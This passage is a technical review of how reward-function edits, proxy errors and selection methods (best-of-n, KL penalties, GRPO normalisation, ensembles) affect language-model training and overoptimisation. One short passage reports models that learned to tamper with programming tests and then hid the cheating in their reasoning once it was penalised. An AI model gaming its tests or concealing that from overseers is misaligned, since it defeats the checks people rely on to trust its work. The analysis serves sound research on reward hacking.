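Edit 1 changed a reward by 27 points and edit 2 by 1.1. Many changes in practice are much smaller, such as when a developer retrains a reward model on slightly different data or adds a small bonus for brevity. If such an edit changes the reward of every output by at most a small amount ε, the reward that a procedure obtains changes little, but the outputs it produces can change a lot.

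If an edit changes the reward for each output by at most ε, a model's expected reward changes by the average of those changes over its outputs, which is also at most ε. The difference between two models' expected rewards therefore changes by at most 2ε, so the edit can reverse which model is chosen only if their original expected rewards were within 2ε of each other. The newly chosen model may behave quite differently, but its expected reward under the original reward function is at most 2ε lower.

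The same limit applies to best-of-n. The edit can change the selected output only if another output in the set scores within 2ε of the best one. Suppose C and D in the four-output example had rewards of 2.00 and 2.01. Raising C's reward by 0.006 and lowering D's by the same amount reverses their order. Under best-of-4, this moves 0.073 of the probability from D to C, which is the chance that four draws include both. The selected output's average score under the original reward falls by less than 0.001. At n = 16, the same edit moves 0.51 of the probability.

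Any two particular long outputs from a language model rarely appear in the same set of samples, so swapping their reward ranking rarely affects best-of-n selection. A small change to the reward function has a large effect when it favours a whole class of outputs over others with nearly the same reward.

Suppose an edit changes each output's reward r by at most ε. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). The edit multiplies exp(r/β) by a factor between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β), and the normalising sum changes by a factor in the same range, so no output's probability changes by a factor of more than exp(2ε/β). Without the penalty there is no such limit. If the edit swaps which of two outputs has the highest reward, all of the optimal policy's probability moves from one to the other.

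As an example, suppose that a model passes a check half of the time and that 30% of its passing outputs are short. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for short passing outputs. The model's expected reward rises only from 0.5 to 0.5015, but the share of short outputs among those that pass can change much more:

| Distribution | Short share, no bonus | Short share, bonus of 0.01 |
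|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 30% |
| Best-of-16 | 30% | 92.6% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.04 | 30% | 35.5% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.001 | 30% | 99.99% |
| Optimum without a penalty | any share | 100% |

For best-of-16, a bonus of one millionth would have the same effect as 0.01, since any bonus breaks the tie.

### Tied actions and the policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) argues that sensitivity to small reward changes explains much of the brittle behaviour of language models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper studies how the optimal policy, which chooses each token to maximise total reward, depends on the reward function. Let Q(s, a) be the highest total reward obtainable after the text s if the next token is a, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for every token of delay. If an edit changes the reward at every step by at most ε, Q changes by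 at most ε/(1 − γ), so Q varies continuously with the reward.

The optimal policy picks the token with the highest Q. A small enough change to the reward leaves this policy unchanged if one token is strictly best after every possible text, but if two tokens tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can decide between them. Xu proves this by adding a small amount to Q for one of the tied tokens and then calculating which reward function would produce the altered values. That reward differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times the amount added, so it can be arbitrarily close to the original. If the policy previously chose at random among m tied tokens, the change moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability to the favoured one, which is 90% when ten tokens tie.

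A token whose Q is more than 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best cannot become optimal, so the jump happens only among options that were already nearly equally good. Such options are common in language, where many phrasings are equally acceptable, and a pass/fail reward gives all passing outputs the same score. Xu therefore suggests adding small terms as tie-breakers, such as a bonus for the right format or a penalty for unnecessary length.

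### Stability through randomness

Xu also proves that rewarding randomness removes the jump. The entropy of a choice, −Σ π · ln π, is zero if the outcome is certain and highest if all options are equally likely. If training adds α times this entropy to the reward at each token, the optimal policy chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Tied tokens then get equal probabilities, and a small edit to the reward changes these only slightly. At any point in the text, the edit moves at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability between tokens. If a whole output counts as a single choice, γ is zero and the limit is ε/(2α).

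A KL penalty limits the effect of a reward edit in the same way. Subtracting β · KL(π‖p) from the expected reward is the same as adding β · ln p to each output's reward and β times the entropy to the objective. The term β · ln p does not depend on the reward function, so an edit to the reward can move at most ε/(2β) of the probability.

An entropy bonus sometimes makes the policy give worse outputs. With α = 1, the optimal policy in the original four-output example gives D only 64% of the time, and its expected reward is 2.49 instead of 3. With α = 0.1, it almost always gives D, but the limit on how much probability a reward edit of 0.1 can move rises from 0.05 to 0.5. A continuous response can still be very steep. In the example with the brevity bonus, β = 0.001 makes the optimal policy continuous in the reward, but a reward edit of 0.01 moves nearly all the probability it could move.

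### Training that stops before the optimum

Xu's theorems concern exact optima, which trained models do not reach. For a fixed number of plain gradient steps, the trained model depends continuously on the reward, even without a penalty. At the same parameters, the edit changes the gradient by at most εM, where M bounds the average length of the vector ∇ ln π(y|x). Each step can also magnify the difference that earlier steps left behind. If L bounds how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, then after T steps with learning rate η, the parameters of the two models differ by at most

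(ε · M / L) · (exp(L · η · T) − 1)

This limit shrinks to zero as ε does, but it grows exponentially with the length of training, so it guarantees very little after long training. It also assumes exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from sampled outputs, the argument applies to the distribution of trained models over many random seeds, because a tiny difference in parameters can make a single run sample a different token and then diverge.

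Plain gradient training also responds slowly to small differences in reward. If a model has only two possible outputs, the number of small training steps needed to raise the probability of the better one from 30% to 90% is inversely proportional to the difference in their rewards. A difference of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many steps as a difference of 1.

GRPO's normalisation removes this protection. Suppose all four outputs in a group pass, and one earns a brevity bonus of 0.01. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, and the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. A bonus of 0.0001 gives the same advantages, but with no bonus they are all zero. If two of the outputs fail instead, the bonus barely changes the advantages. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1.01 give advantages of −1.00, −1.00, 0.99 and 1.01. The small term therefore has its full effect once the model solves a prompt reliably.

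Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the general formula. If R is the task reward, S the added score and λ its weight, the advantage is

[(R − mean of R) + λ · (S − mean of S)] / standard deviation of (R + λ · S)

If R is the same for the whole group, λ cancels. Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The constant makes the response technically continuous, but it weakens the added term only if the spread the term creates is about as small as the constant.

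### Xu's evidence

Most of Xu's empirical evidence reinterprets results from other research groups, and few of these results concern small edits to a reward. In one case, OpenAI models learned to tamper with the tests for programming tasks, and when developers also penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the models learned to hide it. Xu treats this as a jump between strategies but concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. In another, Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to write to a requested length by subtracting 0.0003 from the reward for each token of deviation. The total penalty can be large, since missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3 and missing it by 3,334 tokens subtracts more than a correct answer adds. In a third case, human evaluators rated a model's performance 9.4 points higher after training on human feedback, although its true correctness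 was 1.8 points lower. The reward never changed, so this is evidence that the reward was flawed, not that behaviour is sensitive to edits.

Xu's own experiments come closer to testing this. Xu trained a model that handles text and images, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks. Each class of prompts had its own reward model. Models 1 and 2 used the same data in the same proportions, with only a slight difference in the safety reward model. Model 3 had the same rewards as Model 1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Xu reports large differences between Model 1 and each of the other two on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data.

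Xu doesn't state how large the edit to the safety reward was and reports no repeated runs with an unchanged reward, so readers cannot separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between training runs. The result for Model 3 makes this problem more serious, because if leaving out 200 prompts changes the model substantially, a different random seed might do so too. Xu mentions that run-to-run variation is common and describes the lack of systematic empirical validation as a limitation.

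The settings also made the runs likely to be sensitive to small reward changes. The runs sampled eight outputs per prompt, normalised rewards within each group and used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. With normalised rewards and such a small coefficient, even a reward edit of one hundredth of a standard deviation could in principle shift almost all of the optimal policy's probability to different outputs.

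### Experiments that change one term

Length penalties test this more directly because their size is known. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one by Arora and Zanette. A wrong answer receives a reward of 0, and a correct one receives 1 − α · f, where f rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer relative to the other correct answers for that prompt. With α = 0.01, the penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.01.

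Li and colleagues compared this penalty with plain GRPO after 800 training steps, in two versions labelled 0.01 and 0.2, which appear to be the values of α. They tested the models on AIME24 and on MATH500, which is easier:

| Training | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Length penalty, 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
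| Length penalty, 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

If the label does give the coefficient, a change of at most 0.01 in the reward shortened answers to the easier problems by 77% and lowered the score by 11.2 points. Making the penalty twenty times larger hardly shortened them further. One would expect this if λ cancels, assuming the penalised runs used the same normalisation as plain GRPO. On easy problems, most groups contain only correct answers, so length alone determines the advantages. On AIME24, where groups are more often mixed or entirely wrong, the smaller penalty shortened answers by only 26%.

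However, the cancellation does not explain the loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues' own method, which multiplies the task reward by a factor that falls with length, also ranks the outputs in a group of correct answers by length alone, but it reached 88.7 on MATH500 with 2,405 tokens. The comparison gives one score for each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

A second experiment includes a partial check on this variation. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. Their basic reward is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for syntax, readability and faithfulness to a reference diagram. Invalid outputs receive −1. The training method, a relative of GRPO, also normalises rewards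 within groups, in this case groups of four. They varied one part of the reward at a time, and they also ran the basic reward through two separately written programs that should give identical scores. The syntax scores on 105 test descriptions, averaged over valid outputs, were:

| Starting model | Basic reward, first program | Basic reward, second program | Invalid outputs get 0 | Syntax weight 3/5 instead of 1/3 |
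|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned on examples | 0.869 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.662 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | 0.839 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.769 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on examples | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.750 | 0.881 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.898 |

For Qwen, removing the penalty lowered syntax scores by at least 0.09 from both starting points, while the two runs with the same reward differed by at most 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty matters for that model. For Llama without fine-tuning, two runs with the same reward differed by 0.175, and one produced 39 valid outputs while the other produced 88. Removing Llama's penalty appears to raise the syntax score by 0.186 or 0.011, depending on which run is the baseline.

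Putting more weight on syntax made the fine-tuned Llama model much worse at syntax. Its three scores, 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551, almost match those of the poor run with the basic reward, which were 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546. Both runs may have settled into the same low-quality style, one after a change in the reward weights and the other without any change in the intended reward. Training can therefore produce abrupt differences in behaviour that look like the effect of editing the reward. Rombach and colleagues' significance tests compare the outputs of two trained models across the test descriptions, so they cannot show whether a second training run would reproduce the difference.

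These edits were also not small. The new weights can change a valid output's reward by up to 0.27, and removing the penalty changes an invalid output's reward by 1. Because of the normalisation, however, removing the penalty mostly affects the valid outputs, by increasing the differences between their advantages. In a group with one invalid output and three valid ones that score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, removing the penalty only changes the invalid output's advantage from −1.73 to −1.72, but it widens the gap between the best and worst valid outputs' advantages from 0.13 to 0.29. The same arithmetic applies to Llama, but removing the penalty had no significant effect there after fine-tuning, so other factors must matter too.

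The same reward change can also affect two gradient methods differently. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) multiplied the reward by 1.5 or 3 on the tokens that give the values for a tool call. This improved training with GRPO but destabilised PPO, which the paper attributes to normalising over the whole batch.

### Separating the edit from the random seed

A decisive experiment would train many models with reward edits of several sizes in the same direction, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, using several random seeds for each. If behaviour depends continuously on the reward, the average difference from the unedited runs should shrink towards zero as the edit does. If the dependence is discontinuous, the difference should stay roughly the same size however small the edit is. Comparing only two sizes could mislead, because behaviour may not keep changing in the same direction as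 a reward weight increases. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that outputs became too long both when the weight on brevity was below the weight on accuracy and when it was above it.

The number of runs needed depends on the spread between seeds. A developer needs about 17 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation across seeds at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference twice as large, about six are enough. The results should include every run, not just the averages, because an edit might change how often training ends in one style or another without changing either style.

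Repeating the experiment with and without group normalisation would also test the explanation. On prompts that the model already solves reliably, GRPO should shorten answers about as much with a brevity bonus of 0.001 as with one of 0.1. Under plain policy gradient with the same number of steps, the smaller bonus should have almost no effect on these prompts.

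## Overrated outputs and the limits of selection

If a proxy reward overrates one rare output, best-of-n can return that output almost every time, even though the error barely changes an average over the model's outputs. Suppose the starting model produces an output with probability q, and the proxy wrongly ranks it above all others. Best-of-n returns this output whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

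To see what this costs, let the overrated output be worth 0, and let the true reward of every other output be its percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 1. The proxy ranks these other outputs correctly. The average true reward of best-of-n is then (1 − q)ⁿ · n/(n + 1), because selection works perfectly as long as the overrated output stays out of the pool. For q = 0.001:

| n | Overrated output returned | Average true reward |
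|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.900 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.939 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.896 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

A single error can produce a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured. The peak is near n = 1/√q, long before the overrated output becomes common among the selected outputs.

A pool of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing the overrated output. If it appears, averaging the rewards gives each appearance a weight of one thousandth, while picking the highest reward returns the output itself. The shift to returning it looks abrupt as n grows because developers usually double n or multiply it by ten. Raising the chance of returning the output from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in n, from about 105 to 2,300 samples in this example.

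### Slow start, fast growth

The error affects gradient training much less at first, because its effect on the gradient, like its effect on the expected reward, is proportional to q. But the effect grows if training makes the output more common.

In a model with only two outputs, each with its own logit, let π be the probability of the overrated output and g the amount by which its proxy reward exceeds the other's. The gradient of expected proxy reward with respect to its logit is π(1 − π)g, so while π is small, each training step raises π by an amount proportional to π². With exact gradients, going from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about as many small steps as going from 0.002 to 0.5. A developer who stops training before π reaches 0.002 may never notice that the proxy overrates this output.

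With sampled gradients, the error has no effect until the overrated output is sampled. If the model produces that output with probability q = 0.001, a group of 64 samples contains it about 6% of the time, but the probability that it appears at least once in 100 such groups for the same prompt is 99.8%. Under GRPO, if one output in a group of 64 has a higher reward than the others and the rest are tied, it gets an advantage of 7.9, however small the difference in reward.

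A KL penalty limits an overrated output's final probability, and the limit depends on the size of the error. If all other outputs have equal rewards and the overrated output's reward is higher by g, the optimum multiplies its odds by exp(g/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. An output that starts at a probability of 0.001 reaches one half when g is 6.9 times β. The size of g doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking of rewards.

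### Light and heavy tails

Most proxies have errors on every output, not just one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and study what happens to V as U becomes very high. The result depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

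If V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, a high proxy reward most likely comes from a fairly high value of each, because a very extreme value of either one is far less likely. Now suppose instead that X exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. To reach a proxy reward of 100, an output could combine an error of 97 with a true reward of 3. But an error above 100 is only 6% less likely than one above 97, whereas a true reward above 3 has a probability of just 0.13%. Outputs with very high proxy rewards therefore owe them almost entirely to error. The average true reward of the selected outputs is:

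| Outputs kept, by proxy reward | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both patterns, assuming the true reward V and the error X are independent. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a much lighter tail, the average true reward returns to that of the starting model.

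A KL penalty does not remove the problem. In the heavy-tailed example, outputs with a proxy reward above one million have a probability of about one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds about 0.00015 nats of KL divergence and increases the average proxy reward by about 20, while the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit. They do not show that gradient training would find that model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V is also light-tailed and unbounded, the optimal model's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero.

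One suggested safeguard is a bounded or light-tailed reward function. A developer can bound the proxy reward by passing it through a strictly increasing function that levels off. This removes the extreme rewards that lead KL-penalised training to favour models with overrated outputs, but it does not change which output best-of-n selects, because the outputs keep the same ranking.

Rewards appear to have light tails in the available measurements, though these cover only two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that the results for the larger model on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the highest-scoring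 sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by about 0.02 and its KL divergence from the original model would be 13.35 nats, which is a very small gain for so much divergence. However, 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about errors that occur once in a million outputs.

Light tails are also not enough without independence, and Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice. In the example at the start of this section, all rewards can lie between 0 and slightly above 1, so there is no heavy tail. True reward still falls to zero because one of the worst outputs has the largest error.

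### Expected reward or win rate

Theorists disagree about how serious such errors are for best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by expected true reward. They assume that the proxy's mean squared error ε² is small, averaged over the starting model's own outputs. They then compare best-of-n with any better model π* that the starting model covers well. Their measure of coverage is

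C = average of π*(y|x) / p(y|x) over the outputs of π*

If 5% of the starting model's outputs are correct and π* returns only those, in the same proportions, then C = 20. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method falls short of π* by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²) on some problems.

For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most the sum of two terms, up to constant factors. The first is roughly C/n times the range of the rewards, and it shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second is √(n · ε²), which grows with n because best-of-n can make a wrongly scored output up to n times more likely. In the earlier example, the overrated output has probability 0.001 and an error of about 1, so ε² is about 0.001 and the second term reaches about 1 at n = 1,000.

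A developer can balance the two terms by choosing n, but the bound on the shortfall then scales as ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Ignoring other factors, an ε of 0.001 gives 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-n does no better than this rate at any n. The difficulty arises because n sets both how widely selection searches for good outputs and how far it can move from the starting model.

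*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a March 2026 reply that shares an author, Adam Block, with the earlier paper, reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. It measures success by win rate against the starting model, and the proxy's error by how often the proxy and the true reward rank a pair of the starting model's outputs differently. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

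The problems that Huang and colleagues construct depend on rare outputs with high true rewards. Suppose one output in a thousand has a true reward of 1,000 and all others have at most 1. Compared with a method that finds the rare output, one that always returns the best of the others loses at least 999 points of expected reward but only 0.05 percentage points of win rate.

The theorems therefore don't contradict each other. Both papers find that best-of-n is close to optimal for pass/fail rewards when n is well chosen, and that its performance can deteriorate when n is too large. They differ on which assumptions describe practice. The reply argues, like Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, that comparisons determine only the ranking of outputs, and adds that squared error is a strange measure for a procedure that ignores scale. This argument is persuasive for chat and creative writing, but less so when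 the size of a mistake matters, because a bad answer to one query in a thousand can lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however disastrous it is.

### Choosing how strongly to select

The simplest remedy is to stop at the right n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune for finding it:

1. Sample outputs and score them with both the proxy and the true reward.
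2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u.
3. Calculate how the average true reward changes with n, using the density n·uⁿ⁻¹.
4. Find the n at which this change is zero.

In the example with q = 0.001, the answer is n = 31. The method needs true rewards only once, so the developer can use a judge that would be too expensive to run on every query. A single n for all prompts is still a compromise, because overrated outputs may be common for one prompt and absent for another.

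HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. Suppose that outputs have a true reward of 1 if they lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the proxy's ranking or between the 98.5th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.21 at n = 1, 0.22 at n = 2, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.39 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 1,000, so it has three turning points. The curve has at most one peak if average true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve before trusting the first solution HedgeTune finds.

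Another way to select less strongly is to pick among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). This method, soft best-of-n, becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero and a uniform random choice as β grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, for a fixed β, the distribution of the selected output converges to the tilted distribution as n increases, so the method approximates KL-penalised training without changing any parameters.

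Soft best-of-n also shares that training's sensitivity to reward gaps. If the pool contains A, B, C and D once each and β = 1, it returns D 64% of the time under the original reward, over 99.9% after edit 1 and 38% after edit 2. HedgeTune removes this sensitivity by converting rewards to percentiles.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the responses it scored highest, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. With the top 5% reversed, soft selection with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. This test favours their method because they put the error at the top of the ranking, where selection is most vulnerable.

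In their second, more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, with and without errors in 25% of the labels. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n overoptimised, tuned soft selection reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline. The best setting ignored the proxy if it was misleading from the start.

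### Limiting the weight of any output

Huang and colleagues keep n for the search and use a separate setting to limit how far selection moves the distribution. Their method draws outputs with probability proportional to

p(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

where the program chooses the cutoff c so that the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. To draw from this distribution, the program estimates c from a pool of samples, then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

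The formula exactly maximizes expected reward minus a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which depends on the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities. This penalty suits their measure of error because the average error under any model π is at most √(ε² · average of π/p under π). With a suitable β, the method matches the best possible rate, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. They call the approach pessimistic because it limits reliance on rewards that may be wrong.

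The reply proposes a simpler rule, which draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top 1/M of the pool. The rule uses the ranking only to decide which outputs belong to the top group. In the four-output example with M = 5 and a large pool, the group consists of C and D, so the rule returns C 75% of the time and D 25%, before and after both edits. With M = 20, the rule always returns D before edit 2 and always returns C after it. The rule is therefore sensitive only to ranking changes that move outputs across the group's boundary. Its drawback is that it ignores correct information about which of the top outputs is best.

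The overrated output shows how differently these methods respond to the size of an error. Suppose that the proxy reward of every other output is again its percentile, β is 0.1 and the last three methods have an unlimited pool. The columns compare an overrated output whose proxy reward is barely above 1 with one whose proxy reward is 2:

| Method | Returned, reward near 1 | True reward | Returned, reward 2 | True reward |
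|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-31 | 3.1% | 0.939 | 3.1% | 0.939 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63.2% | 0.367 | 63.2% | 0.367 |
| Soft best-of-n | 1.0% | 0.891 | 99.5% | 0.004 |
| χ² penalty | 0.4% | 0.847 | 1.4% | 0.840 |
| Random choice from the top 1/22 | 2.2% | 0.956 | 2.2% | 0.956 |

Soft selection protects against an overrated output only while its reward lead over the other outputs is small. The linear weights of the χ² method also depend on this lead, but much less. The two settings that select moderately and use only the ranking of rewards do best here, partly because n = 31 and M = 22 suit this error.

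Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the χ² method with best-of-8,192. On GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the χ² method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because the researchers chose its best β but fixed n for best-of-n. According to the reply, best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better in these experiments.

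### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Limits on the whole distribution treat a rare good answer like a rare bad one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the outputs on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network should be less accurate on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from each response's reward and select the response with the highest resulting score.

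They sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K training questions. They then tested it on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
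|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% relative improvement, which compares the best result with the penalty to the result without it at n = 512. Compared with the reward model alone at its best n, the gain is 3.3 points.

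On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model. The reward model clearly did harm at large n, and choosing the most familiar response avoided most of it. This is good evidence that the penalty blocks bad selections, but weaker evidence that it helps a useful reward model find better answers. Format may also explain part of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked first among 1,000 responses one that was wrong and also ignored the required format. With the penalty, it fell to 996th.

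Simpler versions of the small network worked better than more accurate ones. The versions that reproduced the activations most closely reached 78.4% and 80.2% at n = 512, while simpler versions reached 81.3% to 82.2%, apparently because the more accurate networks also reproduced the activations well on unusual responses. Networks trained to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's activations reached at most 74.9%.

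The size of reward gaps matters again, as it does whenever two scores are added, so the method rejects slightly overrated outputs but still selects those with a large enough lead in reward. Yu and colleagues rescale both terms to a standard deviation of one before combining them.

### Several scorers

An older remedy is to require agreement among several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles under best-of-n and PPO, using a larger reward model as the true reward. One version used the lowest reward that any member gave an output, and another subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average reward. Under best-of-n, neither showed any overoptimisation, while a plain average did when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Under PPO, they reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. PPO probably needs the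 penalty because it can keep moving towards outputs that all members overrate, whereas best-of-n only searches the starting model's outputs.

Shared errors limit how much any ensemble can help. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) calculate this limit in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* for equally good scorers with normally distributed errors. If the errors of m scorers have pairwise correlation η, the scorers are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of scorers is equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

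One remedy is to add up the scores with adjustable weights and fit those weights on questions with known answers, using gradient steps that increase the share of correct answers under soft selection. In a test on multiple-choice questions, a deliberately faulty scorer received a negative weight when it was right less than about 40% of the time, because its preference for an answer then suggested that the answer was wrong.

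On GSM8K, the scorers were four small language models, and each score was the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of a response. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 questions and tested them on the remaining 1,119. The accuracies in the table are averages over pools of 20 to 200 responses:

| Model that generates the responses | Single response | Best result with one scorer or a plain sum | Highest weighted score |
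|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Weighting helped most when a weak model generated the responses and a stronger one could judge them. It did not improve results for Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models. None of the scorers was a trained reward model, so the experiment gives little evidence of how fitted weights would handle a reward model's rare, extreme errors. An overrated output that occurs once in a million samples is also unlikely to appear among the responses to the questions used for fitting.

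Fitting the weights also compensates for differences in scale between the scorers, but only for the versions used in the fitting. A developer who later replaces a scorer with a version whose scores are more spread out needs to refit the weights.

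## Wrong verdicts and random rewards in gradient training

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and that it accepts a wrong output with probability f (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability m (a false negative). The harm to gradient training depends on these rates, but even more on whether the errors are random or recur on the same outputs.

Take random errors first. Let v be the true verdict, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker draws its errors afresh at each scoring, and nothing about the output except v affects them, the expected reward is

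E[r | v] = f + (1 − f − m) · v

On average, the noisy reward is a shifted and rescaled copy of the true verdict. The shift cancels from the policy gradient, and the scale factor is J = 1 − f − m (Youden's index). The expected gradient is therefore J · ∇a, where a is the model's probability of giving a correct output. When f + m is below 1, the errors change only the gradient's length, not its direction. When f + m equals 1, correct and wrong outputs pass equally often, and the expected gradient is zero. When f + m is above 1, the expected gradient reverses direction, and training makes the model worse.

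### The same verdicts in selection and in training

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are correct, f = 0.1 and m = 0.2. Out of 100 outputs, on average 16 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so a passing output is correct two times in three. Best-of-n does not change this mix, so a larger n only makes it more likely that something passes:

| n | At least one output passes | Returned output is correct |
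|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 46.2% |
| 16 | 98.8% | 65.9% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 66.7% |

Gradient training on the same verdicts has no such ceiling. Each step follows 0.7 times the true gradient on average, and the next batch of samples comes from the improved model. Once 90% of the outputs are correct, 98.6% of those that pass are correct, even though the checker hasn't improved. A model that is always correct earns 0.8 on average and one that is always wrong earns 0.1, so without a KL penalty the optimum is unchanged.

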